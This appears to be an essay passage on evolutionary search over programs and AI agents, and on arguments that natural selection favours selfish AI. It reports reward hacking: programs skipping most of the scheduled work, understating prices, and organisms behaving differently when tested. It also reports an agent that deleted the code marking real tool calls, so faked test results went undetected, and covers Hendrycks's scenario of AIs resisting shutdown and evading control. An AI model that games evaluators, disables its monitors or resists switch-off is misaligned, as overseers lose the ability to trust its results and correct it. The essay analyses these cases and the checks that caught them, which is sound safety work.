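Google belongs in two columns of the table because it runs AlphaEvolve and competes with other firms. These facts are independent, since Google would face competitors even if it had never run an evolutionary search, and a public institute with no competitors could run one.

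The argument's premises concern only the first fact. Suppose a designer wants the fastest kernel that gives correct answers, and she tests 10,000 variants. She ends up with a different kernel and perhaps a better understanding of the chip, but her goal hasn't changed. The argument would need another premise to show that she must remain open to evolution herself, such as that she can't improve her own goals or methods in any other way, or that she can't escape competition.

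### What a fixed score rules out

A defender of the bigger conclusion can reasonably reply that a designer who sets the score also determines what the search can discover. In the hard maze, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while rewarding closeness to the exit nearly always failed. A breeder who selects wheat only for this year's yield will discard a plant that resists a disease that hasn't arrived yet. On this view, a designer who wants to keep discovering things must eventually give up the score.

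The reply is right that selection discards whatever the score doesn't measure. But a score can rank results without specifying in advance what they will be. For example, the rules of the circle problem fit in one sentence, but nobody could tell what the best packing is just by reading them.

A designer can also change the score and still control it, as the mathematicians did when they rewarded cylinders that nearly touched. She can even let a search adjust the scores. In the Capture the Flag experiment, population-based training evolved each agent's private rewards, but it still chose which agents to copy by their match results, and the agents could not change that rule.

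The same difficulty applies to the outermost score. If match results are the wrong thing to care about, evolution that selects on them won't reveal it. Likewise, if a designer's deepest standards are mistaken, running more searches under those standards won't help her.

Giving up control of selection wouldn't help the designer much either, because it would replace her standard with one that favours whatever spreads fastest. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without a designer, but it also produced cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. She has no particular reason to expect it to favour the discoveries she would wrongly reject. She would do better to run several searches with different scores, keep an archive of odd results and consult people whose standards differ from hers. Controlling selection will probably still make her miss some discoveries, and she can't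 know how many, but that doesn't make control impossible.

### When a high score means nothing

A more immediate danger is that the search maximizes the score in a way the designer didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects fact-checked stories from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed unknown bugs. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to move fast, and some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. In another, an evolutionary system had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so the system produced a program that always returned an empty list.

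Charles Ofria's story comes closest to a loss of control, because his digital organisms copied themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs. When he made those inputs random, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test.

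According to the collection's abstract, researchers usually fix the bug and move on, so these stories don't show how often such cases occur. Recent work on code evolution provides some counts.

#### Three transactions out of 300

The task in one of the IBM experiments was to write a program that schedules 300 database transactions, in three workloads of 100, to finish as quickly as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + *t*), where *t* is the time the schedule takes. The best program that scheduled all 300 transactions had *t* = 227 and scored 4,386. Another had *t* = 46 and scored 21,277, about five times the best result from independent sampling. Oved and colleagues found that this program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 300.

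Anyone would be suspicious of a fivefold gain. A different harness, OpenEvolve, produced a program that skipped only about 45 transactions and scored 4,973. That 13% gain over the best complete schedule looks like ordinary progress.

#### More exploits from the stronger model

When Ishibashi and colleagues had coding agents work on circle packing, their checking agent found exploits only in the stronger model's programs. The weaker model did all the checking, so it may have missed some. But with the checker switched off, only the stronger model's runs produced impossible scores.

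Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that such checks become more necessary as models become more capable. This is plausible because finding a flaw in an evaluator takes skill, but they tested only two models on one task.

#### The missing markers

The DGM's exploit came from an experiment on honesty. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked records of using a tool, including results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to evolve agents that prevented this.

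To detect faked tool use, the researchers had the agent's program insert special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The maximum score was 2. One agent legitimately reached 1.67, partly by removing fake tool use from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could then keep inventing test results undetected.

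The agent was supposed to fix the false test logs, and its exploit was to disable the detector. Some accounts describe this less precisely as the agent falsifying its test logs.

### Why selection spreads an exploit

Independent sampling also finds exploits, because keeping the highest-scoring program out of thousands will select an exploit if one is present. Evolution also copies the exploits it finds into new programs. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains an exploit, so either method needs about 1,000 attempts to find the first. To find another eight, independent sampling needs about 8,000 more attempts, while a harness that always edits the highest-scoring program needs about ten more if four in five edits leave the exploit intact.

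Programs that solve the task legitimately then stop producing descendants. A complete schedule that raises the score from 4,386 to 4,800 is a real advance, but the harness will select an exploit that scores 21,277 over it. Oved and colleagues report in their paper on token costs that, in the worst transaction-scheduling run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit and over a third of all candidates had its score.

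An exploit does more harm than a lucky score because it is part of the program's code, so the program's children inherit it, as they would not inherit luck. The exploit also works every time, so running the program again under the same evaluator produces the same high score.

### Which checks worked

Oved and colleagues audited all five of their tasks. The third column shows how many of the runs they could examine had a best program that failed the check.

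| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | Rerunning the program and counting transactions |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Rerunning the program and measuring what arrived |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 | Comparing the program's network data with the real network |
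| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | A success rate already in the logs |
| Circle packing and Heilbronn triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each | The evaluator's own check of every output |

The false prices were the hardest to catch. Cloudcast's simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program supplied, so a program could deliver everything and still understate the cost, which counting deliveries couldn't detect. The dependable evaluators in this audit checked the finished product against facts that the program couldn't edit.

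Zhang and colleagues also found that exploits were less frequent when the detector's code was hidden from the DGM's agents. This was only a partial remedy, because the agent that deleted the markers couldn't see the detector either. The archive keeps every change an agent makes to its code, so a person can find the deletion by reading the record. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding a component that the agents can't modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

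Ishibashi and colleagues' harness, Vesper, removes flagged candidates from the pool of possible parents, which stops an exploit from spreading even if the model keeps producing it. They say this improved the stronger model's results, but their figures don't really support that. Once a simple cutoff had removed the impossible scores, runs with and without the check reached the same best score of 2.63599. With the weaker model, which had no exploits to remove, the check used up tokens and the best scores were slightly lower. The benefit of such a check is that developers can trust the winning candidate.

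### Hendrycks's argument

In all these cases, a person who notices the exploit can fix the evaluator and start again. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety worries about a process that nobody can restart. He argues from two premises in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures and leaves the surviving designs to be those that spread best.
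2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that their behavior will spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

He supports the first premise by applying Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary because companies and armies want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy, adjust and imitate existing ones, and reuse earlier data and designs even when they train a model from scratch. Some agents will spread more than others because more people adopt them. He thinks the history of AI also fits the premise. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but developers gave up that transparency for the better performance of deep learning.

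He illustrates the second premise by comparing an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and its owner's rivals will want one too. An agent that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off. One careful developer can't prevent this if others are less careful.

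#### Cooperation in nature

One objection is that evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry companions, and worker ants give up reproduction. Hendrycks replies that the usual causes of cooperation wouldn't protect people. For example, animals that trade favours need partners with something to offer, and humans may have little to offer far more capable AIs.

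Helping relatives doesn't extend to us either. Biologists expect an animal to help a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely related they are, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between an AI and a human, *r* is about zero, so no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Competition between groups does favour cooperation within a group, but AIs might form groups without us.

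He also considers whether more intelligent agents would be more moral. That would protect people only if moral truths exist and reasoning can find them, if those truths are good for humans, and if AIs act on them. He says it would be foolish to rely on all three, though he doesn't say that any of them is false.

#### How strong is the selection?

These replies are fairly convincing if the first premise holds, but that premise is weaker. People choose which AIs to buy, and they usually want ones that serve them. Selection by people turned wolves into dogs, most of which are not dangerous to their owners.

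Hendrycks answers this well by arguing that buyers select for AIs that *appear* useful, so the market has the same weakness as the transaction scheduler's evaluator. A product that skips 15% of the work and looks 13% better may win customers until they notice the missing work. Buyers also have little reason to penalize harm to other people. The danger is therefore greatest where failures are hard to see or harm someone else, and smaller where customers can check the product's work.

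He also expects AI to evolve very fast, with perhaps millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But fast copying leads to fast evolution only if selection among the copies is also fast. If customers take three months to decide whether a model is good, the market can select only four times a year, however many copies run in between. This limit would disappear if AIs themselves chose and deployed their successors.

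The word "selfish" makes the conclusion sound more alarming than it is. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts as selfish any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. Its examples include helping people to build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. A perfectly obedient system could do both of these things, so evidence that competition favours "selfish" AI in this sense wouldn't show that it favours AI that deceives its owners or resists being switched off.

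The argument is best read as a conditional warning that if nobody controls the score, the copying or the off switch, there is little reason to expect the results to suit us. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection among AIs. AlphaEvolve's success is almost no evidence about whether that condition will hold, because its users control all three.

### What evolutionary biologists have written

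In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and they think such systems may emerge soon. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the score and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This distinction roughly matches the one between the first and last columns of the table of four questions.

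In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warns that evolving AI systems would be "particularly hard to control". One reason is that they wouldn't have to wait for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that does it, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species. Controlling AI evolution the way breeders do would make a catastrophe less likely, but a system could still escape.

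One critic, Boudry, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks the paper overstates how close we are to it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. That is a reasonable basis for acting early, but it doesn't settle how close the threat is.

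The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the work of biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual" rather than as competitors, as two microbes did when they merged into the ancestor of all complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination. Hendrycks's point about reciprocity would still apply as long as either partner could do without the other.

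Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model. One can imagine an inspector testing whether an agent can obtain computing power without a person's approval, whether it can edit the code that evaluates it, and whether its operators can find and stop every running copy within a set time.
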